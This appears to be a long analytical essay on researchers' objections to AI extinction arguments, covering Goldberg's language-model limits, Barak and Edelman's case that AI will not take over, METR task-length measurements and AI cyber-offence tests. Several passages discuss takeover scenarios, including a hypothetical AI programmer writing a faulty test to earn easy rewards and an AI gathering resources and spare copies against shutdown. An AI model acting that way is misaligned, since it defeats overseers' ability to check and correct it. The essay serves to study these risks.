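Goldberg concedes that people sometimes need to see a picture before they can answer, which a text-only player cannot do, but this is a small hole in the argument. More interestingly, a perfect player would have to be better than the writers. Scientists learn the results they report by running an experiment, but a player who sees only the description of the method has to predict them. Human-level play requires human-level intelligence, but the game does not limit players to that level.

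The argument is about what *perfect* or human-level prediction would require, so it doesn't show that a model that predicts well is intelligent. A model's score is an average penalty, which rare failures barely change. If one word in 10,000 can only be predicted by careful reasoning, and a model gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000 where a good reasoner would be certain, the failure adds about 10 bits on that word but only 0.001 bits per word over the whole text. Two models could therefore have almost identical scores while only one of them could reason. In a study that Goldberg co-wrote, whose abstract appears on the ACL Anthology's page *Yoav Goldberg*, models better at predicting the next word tended to do worse on the reasoning test. Padding a problem with extra text also made models reason worse, well before the text reached the length they could technically handle.

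This gap explains how Goldberg could give his talk and still expect little from large models. On an academic panel around the same time, someone asked what he would do with unlimited computing power. He answered "cockily", in his own word, that he would train a huge language model just to show that it doesn't solve everything. He believed that perfect prediction would amount to intelligence, but that the network designs of the day would never get close to it, however large they were.

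### What he got wrong, and why

Goldberg wrote in 2023 that he had been "sort of" wrong, because the first version of ChatGPT could do everything he had in mind on that panel. He noticed that language models' ability jumped somewhere between 60 billion and 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network.

That observation fits poorly with his 2021 essay, where he wrote that the dangers of language models do not depend on size. If a larger model can do things a smaller one cannot, some of those things may be dangerous. His earlier claim holds for prejudice, which a small model learns as readily as a big one, but not for dangers that come from ability, and the extinction argument is entirely about those dangers.

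Goldberg still thought he had been partly right, because ChatGPT was no longer just a language model in the old sense. A model trained only on text can learn which words go with "blue", but it has nothing to connect the word to blue things. Researchers call this missing connection *grounding*. Goldberg argued, while admitting he was "hand-waving", that developers had added some grounding in three ways.

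One was instructions. Developers paid people to write requests such as "please summarize this text", each followed by a text and its summary. Because the word "summarize" repeatedly came before an actual summary, the model could connect the word to the task. Ordinary text contains such cases too, but Goldberg thought direct teaching worked better, just as a child learns more from being told "this is a dog" than from overhearing adults talk about dogs.

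Another was computer code. A programmer's comment describes in English what the next lines of code do, which gives the model pairs of meaning and form. Goldberg guessed that newer models also trained on programs together with their output, which would link the two even more strongly. A reader objected that code is only another language. That is true of code on the page, but whether a program runs and what it prints don't depend on how anyone talks about it.

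The last addition was human feedback. Goldberg describes it as training on conversations in which two people play a user and an AI, from which the model learned how dialogue works and when to decline a request. He found this the least interesting of the three additions. He describes learning from demonstrations but leaves out rewarding the model for answers that people prefer. In hindsight this was an important omission, since much of later models' reasoning ability comes from learning from reward.

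Another reader asked whether any of this could ground the word "chair" as well as it grounds "summarize". Goldberg replied that grounding was probably possible for only some words, and that he had no way of telling how many.

### Seven limits, three years later

Goldberg then listed seven things he thought language models still could not do or did badly, calling the list informal and incomplete. Six of these assessments have held up to different degrees. The seventh, on mathematics, needs its own discussion because the models' abilities there have changed so much.

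Goldberg argued that language models lack a way to relate the texts they train on to each other. A model that trains on five news stories about one earthquake cannot determine whether they describe one earthquake or five, so he concluded that it could not form a coherent picture of the world from all its training text. Models have since become much better at comparing documents in their prompts. In October 2026 Ai2, the institute whose Israeli branch Goldberg has directed, released AstaBrief, a fairly small model that writes scientific reports with citations. Writing such reports consists largely of working out which papers address the same question. But his complaint was about training, and a model that can compare ten papers in its prompt may still have learned its general knowledge from stories that were not grouped by event.

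Training texts written years apart call Obama, Trump and Biden the current president, and a language model has no direct way of telling which came last. A reader suggested attaching a date to every text. Developers have mostly worked around the problem by giving a chatbot today's date and letting it search the web. It can then find out who is president, but this does not put its older knowledge in chronological order.

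*Knowing what it knows.* A model produces the next word in the same way whether it has good grounds for it or is guessing. Goldberg allowed that human feedback had taught models to be careful about some questions. But he found that once a model got past refusing and started to write, it would make things up about the subject it had just said it knew nothing about. Models have improved less in this respect than in raw ability. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted three proofs that had to be withdrawn within days and 14 more that needed repairs, even among the mathematical results that OpenAI chose to publish in October 2026. They note that repairs are normal in research mathematics, and human authors also believe their own mistakes. A more informative figure would be how often the model reported success on the thousands of problems it failed to solve.

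Models learn what is common, so Goldberg doubted that they could remember something mentioned only once or list every instance of something. He was less sure of this than of his other criticisms, and the evidence is mixed. The privacy attacks that Bender and colleagues described work because models retain specific details about particular people. Producing a complete list is harder, because a model gets no signal that it has left something out. In 2026, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua complained that rare cases demand vastly more data for small gains, which is consistent with Goldberg's doubt.

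Goldberg thought the models' need for data might be their biggest technical problem. They had read trillions of words. It didn't bother him that children need far fewer, since a machine need not copy people to be useful. He worried about the many languages, including his native Hebrew, that have much less text than that. He thought translating into English and back would not be enough, because even "a city" or "politeness" means something different in another place. When one reader suggested that evolution had already trained human babies, Goldberg replied that babies are not born with a vocabulary or a knowledge of facts.

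Models still need enormous amounts of text, but they handle Hebrew better than Goldberg feared. In December 2025, the Israeli computational linguistics meeting ISCOL included a study of how models reason over long Hebrew documents (*Posters*, 2025). Such a study would have little point if models could barely read Hebrew.

A network stores what it has learned about grammar and reasoning in the same numbers as its facts about particular people and places. Goldberg argued that a more modular design, which separated the two, might let developers use less data for each new language, control prejudice more easily, and get "almost for free" a model that can distinguish what it has information about from what it doesn't. Many researchers were already connecting models to outside documents. He suspected there was a more fundamental solution, but added that "history has proven I don't have great intuitions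 about such things". Looking up documents is now routine, and AstaBrief depends on it, but it doesn't separate facts from grammar and reasoning inside the network.

### Mathematics in 2026

Goldberg's doubts about language models' mathematical ability began with how they process numbers. They break text into pieces that don't correspond to any sensible number system, so they may split 4,817 into "48" and "17", and their design doesn't include the fact that 18 is one more than 17. He was surprised that they could do any arithmetic, and he doubted that they would improve much unless developers added "some more explicit modeling" of numbers.

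In August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with solutions found by an internal version of its Astra model. All ten together used about $2,000 of computing at the company's list prices for a cheaper model. On October 6 it released more, announcing them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported that the release contained 722 papers in 372 groups and that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems.

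Leech and colleagues estimate that 63% of the 372 were complete solutions and another 27% solved special cases. The model therefore fully solved about 234 open problems, or roughly 6% of those it tried. Most of the results were general proofs. Only about a fifth were counterexamples, which a machine might find by searching through cases. OpenAI supplied a full proof for 42% of the results in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step.

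How the model found the math results also matters for Goldberg's prediction. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), a single agent produced almost all of them from a single prompt. This suggests that engineers had not added the "explicit modeling" he asked for by building a special mathematical system around the language model. OpenAI estimated that an average result took as much computing as about three hours of its ChatGPT Pro service.

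On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the places where a function called zeta equals zero, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. This tightly limits how far the number of primes up to any point can stray from its expected value. Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting to the full problem and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late on, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Unlike most of the October results, this was joint work.

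The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, with no ordinary paper to read. The next day the organizations behind Lean and its mathematical library declared their "full confidence" in it, in a statement quoted in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026). As well as ruling out bad steps, checkers confirmed that the theorem was the one already in the library, with no altered definitions or added assumptions, according to 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026). They also ran the proof through several checking programs written independently of Lean's own, one of which took less than 28 minutes.

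Goldberg may have been right that word pieces represent numbers poorly. But research mathematics consists mostly of argument, which models were able to learn from text and reward. His forecast failed in much the same way as his answer on the panel. Both times he inferred from a model's design what it would never do, but larger models and new kinds of training got past the obstacle without removing it.

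### What follows for the extinction argument

Goldberg was writing about whether machines understand language, and none of the five premises of the extinction argument is about understanding. Premise 1 requires AI to exceed people in the abilities that bring power. The October proofs suggest that a system could do that while failing any philosopher's test of understanding. Goldberg himself gave little weight to the question of "real" understanding, so it is hard to cite him in support of the view that language models can't be dangerous because they are only parrots.

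Some of the limits Goldberg describes would still hold back a system trying to gain power. An agent that has to get 50 steps right in a row, and manages each with 98% reliability, completes the whole plan about 36% of the time. If it could identify the steps it was unsure of, it could check those and do much better, so a poor sense of its own knowledge is a handicap in long tasks. An agent would also be held back in situations that were rare in its training. Poor Hebrew would not be a safeguard, however, because an AI could do a great deal of harm in English.

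Goldberg described these as limits on what models could do in January 2023, calling them "currently challenging" and proposing ways to overcome several of them. Anyone who bases a lasting capability objection on his list has to explain why the remaining limits will hold when the one on mathematics did not. The best available answer is that mathematics is unusually easy for machines to learn, because a computer can check a proof and no similar check exists for a political strategy. That is a reason to expect uneven progress, and it may delay other abilities, but it doesn't show that they are out of reach.

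The essay leaves premise 2 open, because Goldberg doesn't discuss whether a model has goals. His guessing game does imply that a very good predictor must be able to work out what a scheming character would do next in order to continue a novel. Writing a schemer's next move is different from scheming, and the game gives no reason to think that a predictor would prefer one ending to another. But a developer who wanted an agent could use the ability to predict a schemer's moves to plan real actions.

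When readers pressed Goldberg on whether grounding was essential for AGI, he answered on January 13, 2023 that he did not want to enter that debate, since his interests "were never around achieving AGI/Strong-AI". He does not reject the extinction argument or call it a poor priority in either of these two essays, so they don't make him a public skeptic. He addressed rogue AI directly in posts from 2025.

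## 2022–2023: Replies to the extinction warnings

Goldberg declined to debate AGI in January 2023, but two open letters soon made the subject hard to avoid. On March 22 the Future of Life Institute asked AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest language model, for at least six months. Its letter listed dangers including propaganda, job losses and the loss of control over civilization. On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Bengio and many other academics. Unlike the pause letter, the statement didn't call for a specific remedy, so people who disagreed about what to do could sign it together.

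There is too little evidence of how researchers working in Israel replied in 2023 to assign any of them a kind of rejection that year. It includes no direct reply to either letter by Goldberg, by AI21's founders Shoham and Goshen, or by professors at the Technion and Tel Aviv University, though a proper search of Hebrew newspapers, broadcasts and social media might well find some. In Shanghai that September, Shashua called alignment a pressing issue, which is closer to agreeing with the letters than to rejecting them. Shalev-Shwartz's slides about unworried researchers cite nothing later than February and may be older than both letters.

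### Barak and Edelman on short-term and long-term goals

The most developed answer to the extinction arguments appeared a few months before the letters. Boaz Barak, the émigré at Harvard, and Ben Edelman, then a doctoral student there, published *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* on Barak's blog in late 2022. They insisted that they were not "AI skeptics" and expected AI to overtake people within a few decades at software engineering, hacking, marketing and parts of science. For the sake of argument, they also granted that a single system might far outperform everyone across many fields, and that someone might build an AI that carries out plans lasting years.

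They denied that such a system would win. This is mainly a control objection, aimed at premise 4 of the extinction argument, because they think people would keep enough of an advantage to stay in charge. It is also partly an agency objection, because they doubt that the most useful systems need far-reaching goals.

They say an AI has a goal if the simplest explanation of its past actions is that it was trying to reach that goal. They call a goal *long-term* if it takes planning on the scale of a world takeover, over a long time and among many people with their own plans. Maximizing a company's value over the next decade is a long-term goal, while winning a chess game, choosing stocks for next week and writing a program that meets a list of requirements are short-term goals.

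Work counts as short-term if people can judge it on its own merits. Designing a bridge is short-term, even though the bridge may stand for a century, because engineers can test the design before anyone builds it. Setting a company's ten-year strategy is long-term because nobody can be confident that the strategy is good until the company has tried it. The distinction doesn't depend on whether a system acts in the world or only answers questions, since short-term systems may drive cars or trade shares.

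From this, Barak and Edelman conclude that a hostile AI with long-term goals could take over only if, in several important fields, AIs with such goals were far more useful than any others. A country or company that refused to use them would then fall behind. They argue that by the time a hostile AI of this kind exists, people will have powerful short-term systems to write their software, look for security holes and simulate the results of decisions. The AI would have to beat people who have that help, rather than humanity as it is today.

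Barak and Edelman picture a contest between two firms, one led by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. An AI adviser might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the managers could then check whether market share grew. An AI chief executive would need to do better than that to justify its position. It might make moves like a queen sacrifice in chess, which makes sense only because of a vast tree of possible replies and counter-replies. The board would have to follow such a plan for years without measurable progress. Barak and Edelman call this "three-dimensional chess" and doubt that it would benefit the firm or that a sensible board would agree to it.

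### Why extra planning power may bring little

Barak and Edelman's main reason is that the world is too noisy for very long-term plans to work. Heavy computation greatly improves weather forecasts for the days ahead, but much further out, the best model does hardly better than the seasonal average. They think business and politics are similar, and that a superior mind would run into the same limit as everyone else.

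They give no formula, but the textbook case of chaos makes the point precise. Suppose that small errors in a forecast double every *τ* days. A forecaster who starts with an error of *e* and can tolerate an error of *E* can then see ahead for

*T* = *τ* log₂(*E*/*e*)

days. If errors double every two days, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately adds about 20 days. Another thousandfold improvement adds 20 more. Enormous gains in ability therefore buy small extensions of foresight.

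Their evidence from human careers is weaker. They cite scores from Swedish army entrance exams, which another research team had matched to men's later occupations. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean and chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees about 0.85, although the executives earned three times as much. Barak and Edelman argue that if raw mental power were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above the mean. But in the same data, executives' scores rise with company size, from 0.4 for the smallest firms to 0.6 and then 0.85, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that ability stops mattering as decisions grow larger. The data also cover only humans, so they are a poor guide to a machine with abilities far outside the human range.

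The essay has a further set of arguments about training. Suppose an AI learning from experience receives its reward only after *H* steps, and every step carries a chance *d* of a dead end. The chance of reaching the reward is then

(1 − *d*)^*H*.

With *d* at 1%, only about one in 23,000 attempts of 1,000 steps succeeds. An AI that hardly ever reaches the reward has almost nothing to learn from. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, avoided this problem because a game has few legal moves and a computer can return to any position and try again. A company can't be returned to an earlier point in this way.

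Barak and Edelman expected developers to build powerful systems by rewarding them for short stretches of work. They estimated that an office worker takes in about 2 million word pieces a year, while a future model might train on a trillion. They equated this with 5 million years of work, but a trillion divided by 2 million is 500,000. With either figure, most of what the model can do would come from its training rather than from experience on the job.

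Barak and Edelman also doubted that long-term goals would arise from short-term rewards. Their example was an AI programmer that earns a reward whenever its code passes a test. Once in use, it also writes the tests for its own later work. It could write one faulty test, accepting a low score now in return for easy rewards from then on. Barak and Edelman said it would have no reason to do this, because its training rewarded each task separately and never the total. They acknowledged in a footnote that training in short episodes might produce long-term goals by accident, but they expected preventing this to be easier than giving a long-term planner the right goals.

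Finally, people don't need to match a machine's intelligence to check its work. Theoretical computer scientists have long emphasized that checking an answer is generally easier than finding it. Undergraduates can learn quantum mechanics, although it took thousands of years to discover. The proofs of 2026 support this, but only for mathematics.

### Where the argument is weak

A reader commenting on the blog objected that an AI needs only one plan that people can't counter, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that no such plan exists. That demands too much, since nobody could prove this about any opponent. But the reader correctly recognizes that the argument is a claim about what is likely, which is how Barak and Edelman present it.

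Another reader thought Barak and Edelman had attributed long-term goals to the wrong professions. Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes, long before Grigori Perelman made it work, while company directors often look no further than the next quarter and politicians no further than the next election. If the best science depends on thinking that far ahead, the best AI scientist may need long-term goals, which Barak and Edelman deny. The evidence so far favours Barak and Edelman, since OpenAI's proofs of October 2026 came mostly from single prompts and a mathematician steered Claude towards its own proofs.

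Chess is an awkward precedent for Barak and Edelman. They note that in the 1990s and 2000s, people working with chess programs consistently beat programs playing alone. They know of no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero, presumably because the human partner would now contribute nothing. A human chief executive with AI advisers is the same kind of team. Barak and Edelman can reply that the world is much less predictable than a chessboard, but their argument then depends entirely on that unpredictability.

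Noise may not protect people as well as they hope, because the chaos formula limits how far ahead anyone can predict but not how well they can react. A sailor who can't forecast next week's wind can still adjust the sails every minute. Similarly, a system that detects a change and responds a hundred times faster than its rivals could beat them without any deep plan.

An unpredictable future also makes money, computers and spare copies of oneself more useful, because they help in almost any situation. This is close to Bostrom's reasoning about shutdown. An AI that gathers resources whenever it can does not need to foresee how it will use them. The essay is therefore much more convincing against a secret twenty-year plot than against a gradual loss of control in which every step looks sensible at the time.

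### METR's measurements of task length

METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measurements of how long a task AI can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's *time horizon* as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the system should succeed half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and security, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI system six times on every task and fits a curve relating the system's success rate to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

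A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, and an AI usually finishes them faster. It doesn't mean that the AI can do half of all two-hour jobs. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new results from longer, more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a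 person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

If that rate continued, models would reach tasks that take a working year, about 2,000 hours, after fewer than six doublings, in the summer of 2028. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans, including tasks that some or all of the human testers failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but growth is so fast that an error of that size would move the 2028 date by only about four months. The reanalysis could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, in which case the doubling time itself might be wrong.

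These figures weaken one of Barak and Edelman's arguments more than their conclusion. They were right that success falls exponentially with the number of steps if the rate of dead ends stays the same, but developers have evidently found ways to keep reducing that rate. By the formula above, an AI succeeds half the time on tasks of about 0.69/*d* steps. That is 69 steps if 1% of steps lead to a dead end and 690 if 0.1% do, so halving the rate doubles the length of task. The claim that training covers only short stretches also becomes less reassuring as developers reward longer pieces of work.

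A week-long programming task is still short-term in Barak and Edelman's sense. METR's standard tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a computer can score. A machine that succeeds at them is an excellent engineer, which is what Barak and Edelman predicted.

The newer tasks come closer to testing Barak and Edelman's view of leadership. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs clearly useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. These results fit the forecast that machines would gain less where success is hard to check, but they don't confirm Barak and Edelman's explanation that noise makes extra skill worthless. If that were the reason, models and people would do about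 equally well. The models seem to lack a skill that people have, and developers may yet find a way to train it.

Barak and Edelman expected AI to surpass people at hacking, among other fields, but hoped that defenders would use the same tools first and keep hostile systems out. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, provides a test of that hope. Two OpenAI models broke into a hardened simulated company network in every completed run without human help, although their safeguards were off, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave them extra starting access. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), so a company could afford to have a model attack its network and then repair the holes. But attackers could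 still choose networks whose owners had not done this.

### Barak's move to alignment work

In 2022, Barak and Edelman complained that safety researchers concentrated on giving AI the right goals. They wanted more work on prevention, which they compared to putting locks on doors, and suggested using AI to help write provably secure software. Barak has since moved closer to the people the essay argued with, and now works on OpenAI's alignment team while remaining a professor at Harvard.

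The change was gradual. In April 2023, three weeks after the pause letter, Barak wrote up a three-hour lecture on safety for his students as *Thoughts on AI safety*. He defines the subject broadly, as protecting individuals or society from harm, and does not suggest that it is a distraction. His list of dangers begins with products that fail, such as self-driving cars that kill people.

By January 2025, Barak's tone was more urgent. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) opens with the claim that "AI safety will not be solved on its own". Barak argued that an automated AI scientist would not solve it either, and that detecting bad behavior matters more than preventing it, a shift from his emphasis on locks in 2022. He wanted developers to aim for systems that comply with reasonable instructions, instead of trying to instill human values in them. He returned to compliance that June in a post,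 "Machines of Faithful Obedience", and by then he was preparing a course on AI safety.

In one of the six theses, Barak kept the core of the earlier essay by arguing that humanity can survive a superintelligence whose goals are not aligned with ours. In early 2025 he still rejected the argument that misalignment would lead to extinction, although he now thought that avoiding misalignment would take deliberate work. He therefore remained partly a public skeptic, and is counted among the émigrés.

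In March 2026, he reviewed the evidence in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*. He saw AI's abilities improving exponentially, with progress perhaps even speeding up as AI helps to develop AI. In 2022, he and Edelman had expected limits on data and computing power to restrain that kind of self-improvement. He also found that more capable models were better aligned by several measures, but that the improvement was too small for what was now at stake. Developers still couldn't make models robust against people who deliberately try to make them misbehave. He added that AI had arguably passed the level at which human supervision alone could keep it safe. The 2022 essay relied on a supervisor checking short pieces of work, which is no longer enough to support its whole argument.

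In July 2026, Barak turned a lecture into an essay titled *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026). It starts with the golden age that AI might bring, including cures for most diseases and a shorter working week, then turns to how people might fail to reach it. Barak says that these opinions are his own and not his employer's. He thinks people can manage the danger, as might be expected of a researcher paid by OpenAI. His admission that safety work is not keeping up deserves more weight because it is unflattering to OpenAI.

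### Moshe Vardi's signature

Moshe Vardi signed the May 2023 statement even though he considers extinction by AI very unlikely. He earned his doctorate at the Hebrew University and is a professor at Rice University in Texas, so he also counts as an émigré. He has worked on automated reasoning for almost fifty years and has warned for more than a decade that AI will take people's jobs.

In *AI Will Take Our Jobs But SPARE Our Lives*, the podcaster Liron Shapira asked Vardi for the probability that AI and other causes would wipe out humanity by 2050. Shapira's own figure is 50%. Vardi resisted giving a number, then agreed to "less than one percent" but warned that such figures come out of thin air. Later he said he would drive from Houston to Austin for a $10,000 lecture if the chance of dying were one in a million, but not if it were 1%. He did not think the risk of extinction was as high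 as 1%, but he put the chance that we will be "screwed" at 50%.

By "screwed" he means mass unemployment, political resentment and people losing the habit of thinking. He expects the next wave of automation to hit low-skilled office workers. He says that factory workers who lost their jobs also lost their sense of worth, and that their anger has changed American politics. He refuses to write with AI because he discovers what he thinks by writing. He also worries about young people who find an artificial friend easier than a real one.

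This is a priority objection, but Vardi supports it with several of the others. He has little objection on capability. He sees no reason in principle why a machine could not do everything a human brain can, and he would bet against that happening by 2030 but not by 2050. His agency objection is that today's agents have no desires of their own. A program that books flights, for example, doesn't start wanting to be rich. For his control objection, he points to nuclear weapons, which people have so far managed with treaties and with systems that require two people to launch a missile.

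Shapira pressed him on the last point, asking whether millions of AI geniuses in a data center could kill everyone if ordered to. Vardi replied that people would build protections and would not let a "random janitor" type such a command. That is a reason to think the order will never be given, but it leaves open whether the machines could carry it out. It will not reassure anyone who expects companies to be careless, and Vardi himself says that profit drives them and that society has little control over what they do.

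The conversation did change his mind about one thing. He had always taken "doom" to mean an AI that decides to get rid of people. Thinking about nuclear accidents, he said he was revising his beliefs as he spoke. He described a crisis between China and the United States in which AI controls the nuclear forces and people set off a war, causing a disaster through AI. This could kill a great many people, but it falls outside the extinction argument as defined here because no AI needs to escape anyone's control.

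Vardi told Shapira that he doesn't necessarily agree with everything in a statement he signs. He signed this one to ask for society to have a say in AI. He objected to companies developing it for profit with no regulation and, because of the contracts users click through, no liability.

Vardi's signature is therefore good evidence that he wants public control of AI, but not that he expects extinction. A one-in-1,000 chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths, so someone could agree with the statement as written, and want governments to work on the risk, while thinking extinction very improbable. Other signatories may well mean what MIRI takes them to mean, and one interview can't show how many are like Vardi. But counting the Israeli names on the statement would only measure support for it. To learn how likely the signatories think extinction is, someone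 would have to ask them, as Shapira did.

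## 2024–2026: AI21's founders on unreliable models and narrow superintelligence

Moshe Vardi signed an extinction warning even though he didn't expect extinction. Yoav Shoham of AI21 Labs thinks such warnings go too far, mainly because today's machines make too many mistakes. Amnon Shashua, who founded the company with Shoham and Ori Goshen, also worries about these mistakes, but he is trying to eliminate them to build a superintelligence for science and engineering. If he succeeds, Shoham's best argument against the warnings will no longer apply.

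### Shoham's answer to Hinton

Shoham was born in Haifa, studied at the Technion and taught at Stanford for about three decades. He founded the AI Index, an annual report on trends in the field, and has headed the scientific advisory committee of Israel's national AI program since June 2023. In August 2024 he discussed AGI and his worries about AI in *Yoav Shoham on What Machines Understand About Us*, a podcast episode from the Israeli venture-capital firm Aleph. He made his case against the extinction argument in two later newspaper interviews.

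In the first, Globes' *Yoav Shoham* (March 30, 2025), the reporters asked about Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google in 2023 to warn about AI. Shoham said he had great respect for Hinton but disagreed with him. He said that whether machines can compete with human intelligence was "a very open question" and that nobody really knew the answer, but he thought it was "a stretch" to go from there to "death notices for the human race". He guessed that machines would increasingly help people over the next 20 years. In 200 years or so, he said, people might have machines in their bodies, and the question would be where to draw the line between person and machine.

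These remarks make Shoham a public skeptic, though they don't show which premise he rejects. He is right that a machine as clever as people wouldn't necessarily kill them, but he doesn't discuss premises 2 to 4, which concern its goals and whether people can stop it. His uncertainty about whether machines can match people also gives no reason to be confident that they won't.

Shoham gave the second interview during a war with Iran. Calcalist's *Both the utopia and apocalypse scenarios ignore AI's limitations* dates from April or May 2026, since it mentions that Israelis had barely celebrated Passover, which ended in early April. Shoham argued that people who promise a world without programmers and people who warn of the end of humanity both make the mistake of believing in the technology's unlimited potential and ignoring its limits. In Calcalist's paraphrase, he doesn't expect AI to destroy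 the world "anytime soon".

The extinction argument doesn't require AI to have unlimited power, though some enthusiasts and some pessimists do talk as if it will. Cappelen and colleagues imagined a disaster with machines no cleverer than people. The argument is also about future systems, and Shoham told Calcalist that although there was too much hype in the short term, over the next decade the hype "may actually be insufficient". His capability objection is therefore about the next few years and doesn't commit him to any lasting limit on what AI can do.

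### Fakes and the information democracy needs

Shoham told Globes that he worried less about AI being too smart than about it being "too dumb". He said it can do astonishing work and still be "as dumb as a rock". He argued that a business can't use a system that is brilliant 95% of the time and produces nonsense the other 5%, especially since the nonsense is hard to spot in long, fluent answers. Citing Amazon's cloud-computing division, he said companies launch only 6% of the AI projects they test, and he blamed this mainly on inaccuracy. A year later he also mentioned cost and the difficulty of finding out how a model reaches its conclusions, so inaccuracy may explain less of the low launch rate than he first suggested.

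Apart from stupidity, he fears the erosion of the shared information on which liberal democracy depends, because people have increasing trouble telling what is true and a growing share of what they read is deliberately false. AI's ability to copy faces and voices "really scares" him. He can no longer trust that a familiar face on television belongs to the person he recognizes, and he said this keeps him up at night.

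This is partly a priority objection, since Shoham puts a present harm ahead of a distant one. But it is in some tension with the complaint that AI is too dumb. A faked voice is dangerous because the imitation is good, and a forger doesn't need a system that gets facts right. The worry also bears on premise 4 of the extinction argument, that people can't correct or stop the AI. To stop a dangerous system, people first have to agree that it is dangerous, which is harder when nobody can trust a recording.

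Both sides also worry about opacity. Shoham says that language models usually can't explain their reasoning, and that the explanations they give afterwards don't describe how they reached the answer. A bank may refuse to buy such a system for that reason. Someone worried about control would add that a supervisor who can't see how a system makes decisions may also miss what goal it is pursuing. Shoham compared today's AI to a brilliant employee who could destroy the company with a wave of the hand. The comparison gives companies a good reason not to use such a system, but it also implies that the system could be dangerous.

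### Knowledge without understanding

Shoham also distinguishes knowing from understanding. In his view, a model that gives correct answers but also produces nonsense doesn't understand its subject. People who understand something can explain it and have a compact way of representing it.

His example is multiplication. A table of the products of all 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers would fill a library shelf but still not cover five-digit numbers. The method children learn at school fits on one page and works for numbers of any length, so someone who has it understands multiplication in a way that someone who has only memorized the table does not.

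Shoham does not rule out machine understanding in principle. Announcing a seminar in which he discussed the question, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) placed him on the side of Alan Turing, who thought machines could understand, against Ada Lovelace and the philosopher John Searle, who thought they could not. He expects future systems to combine the statistical methods of language models with older methods that use explicit rules. He notes that a chatbot can already use a calculator instead of doing a sum badly itself.

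The calculator example weakens the distinction as an argument about danger. A language model with a calculator gets the right product whether or not it understands multiplication, and the extinction argument depends on what the combined system can do. The distinction is more useful for predicting where a system will fail. A model that relies on something like a long table should do well on familiar problems and badly on new ones. Shoham's point is therefore a prediction about performance that researchers can test on later models.

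### How errors add up

Shoham's 95% figure applies to single answers. An agent has to carry out many steps, and its mistakes add up like the dead ends Barak and Edelman describe. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 20 steps correctly only about 36% of the time, if its errors are independent and it can't repair them. This supports Shoham's claim that a system can be impressive in a demonstration and useless for a long job.

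Without any improvement to the model, a check after every step that catches and repairs 90% of the errors would cut the error rate from 5% to 0.5% and raise the chance of completing all 20 steps to about 90%. A check that catches only half of the errors would raise that chance to about 60%.

| Share of errors repaired | Success per step | Success over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 36% |
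| 50% | 97.5% | 60% |
| 90% | 99.5% | 90% |

Shoham accepts this reasoning, because his company sells such checks. A week before the Globes interview, AI21 launched Maestro, a system that supervises language models, including competitors' models, to reduce their errors. He said that the models themselves would always be somewhat inaccurate and that the industry's future lay in this kind of oversight. By 2026 he described Maestro as managing several agents working in parallel. If he is right about oversight, the unreliability he complains of will decrease, and machines will be able to carry out longer plans.

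Unreliability also gives less protection when a task allows many attempts. An agent that succeeds 36% of the time has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent tries and a 99% chance in ten. This matters more for breaking into a computer, where one success is enough, than for answering customers, where nearly every answer must be right. Retrying helps less when a model repeats the same mistake. Still, at least one dangerous ability is already reliable, since the two OpenAI models that the AI Security Institute tested in 2026 broke into its simulated company network in every completed run.

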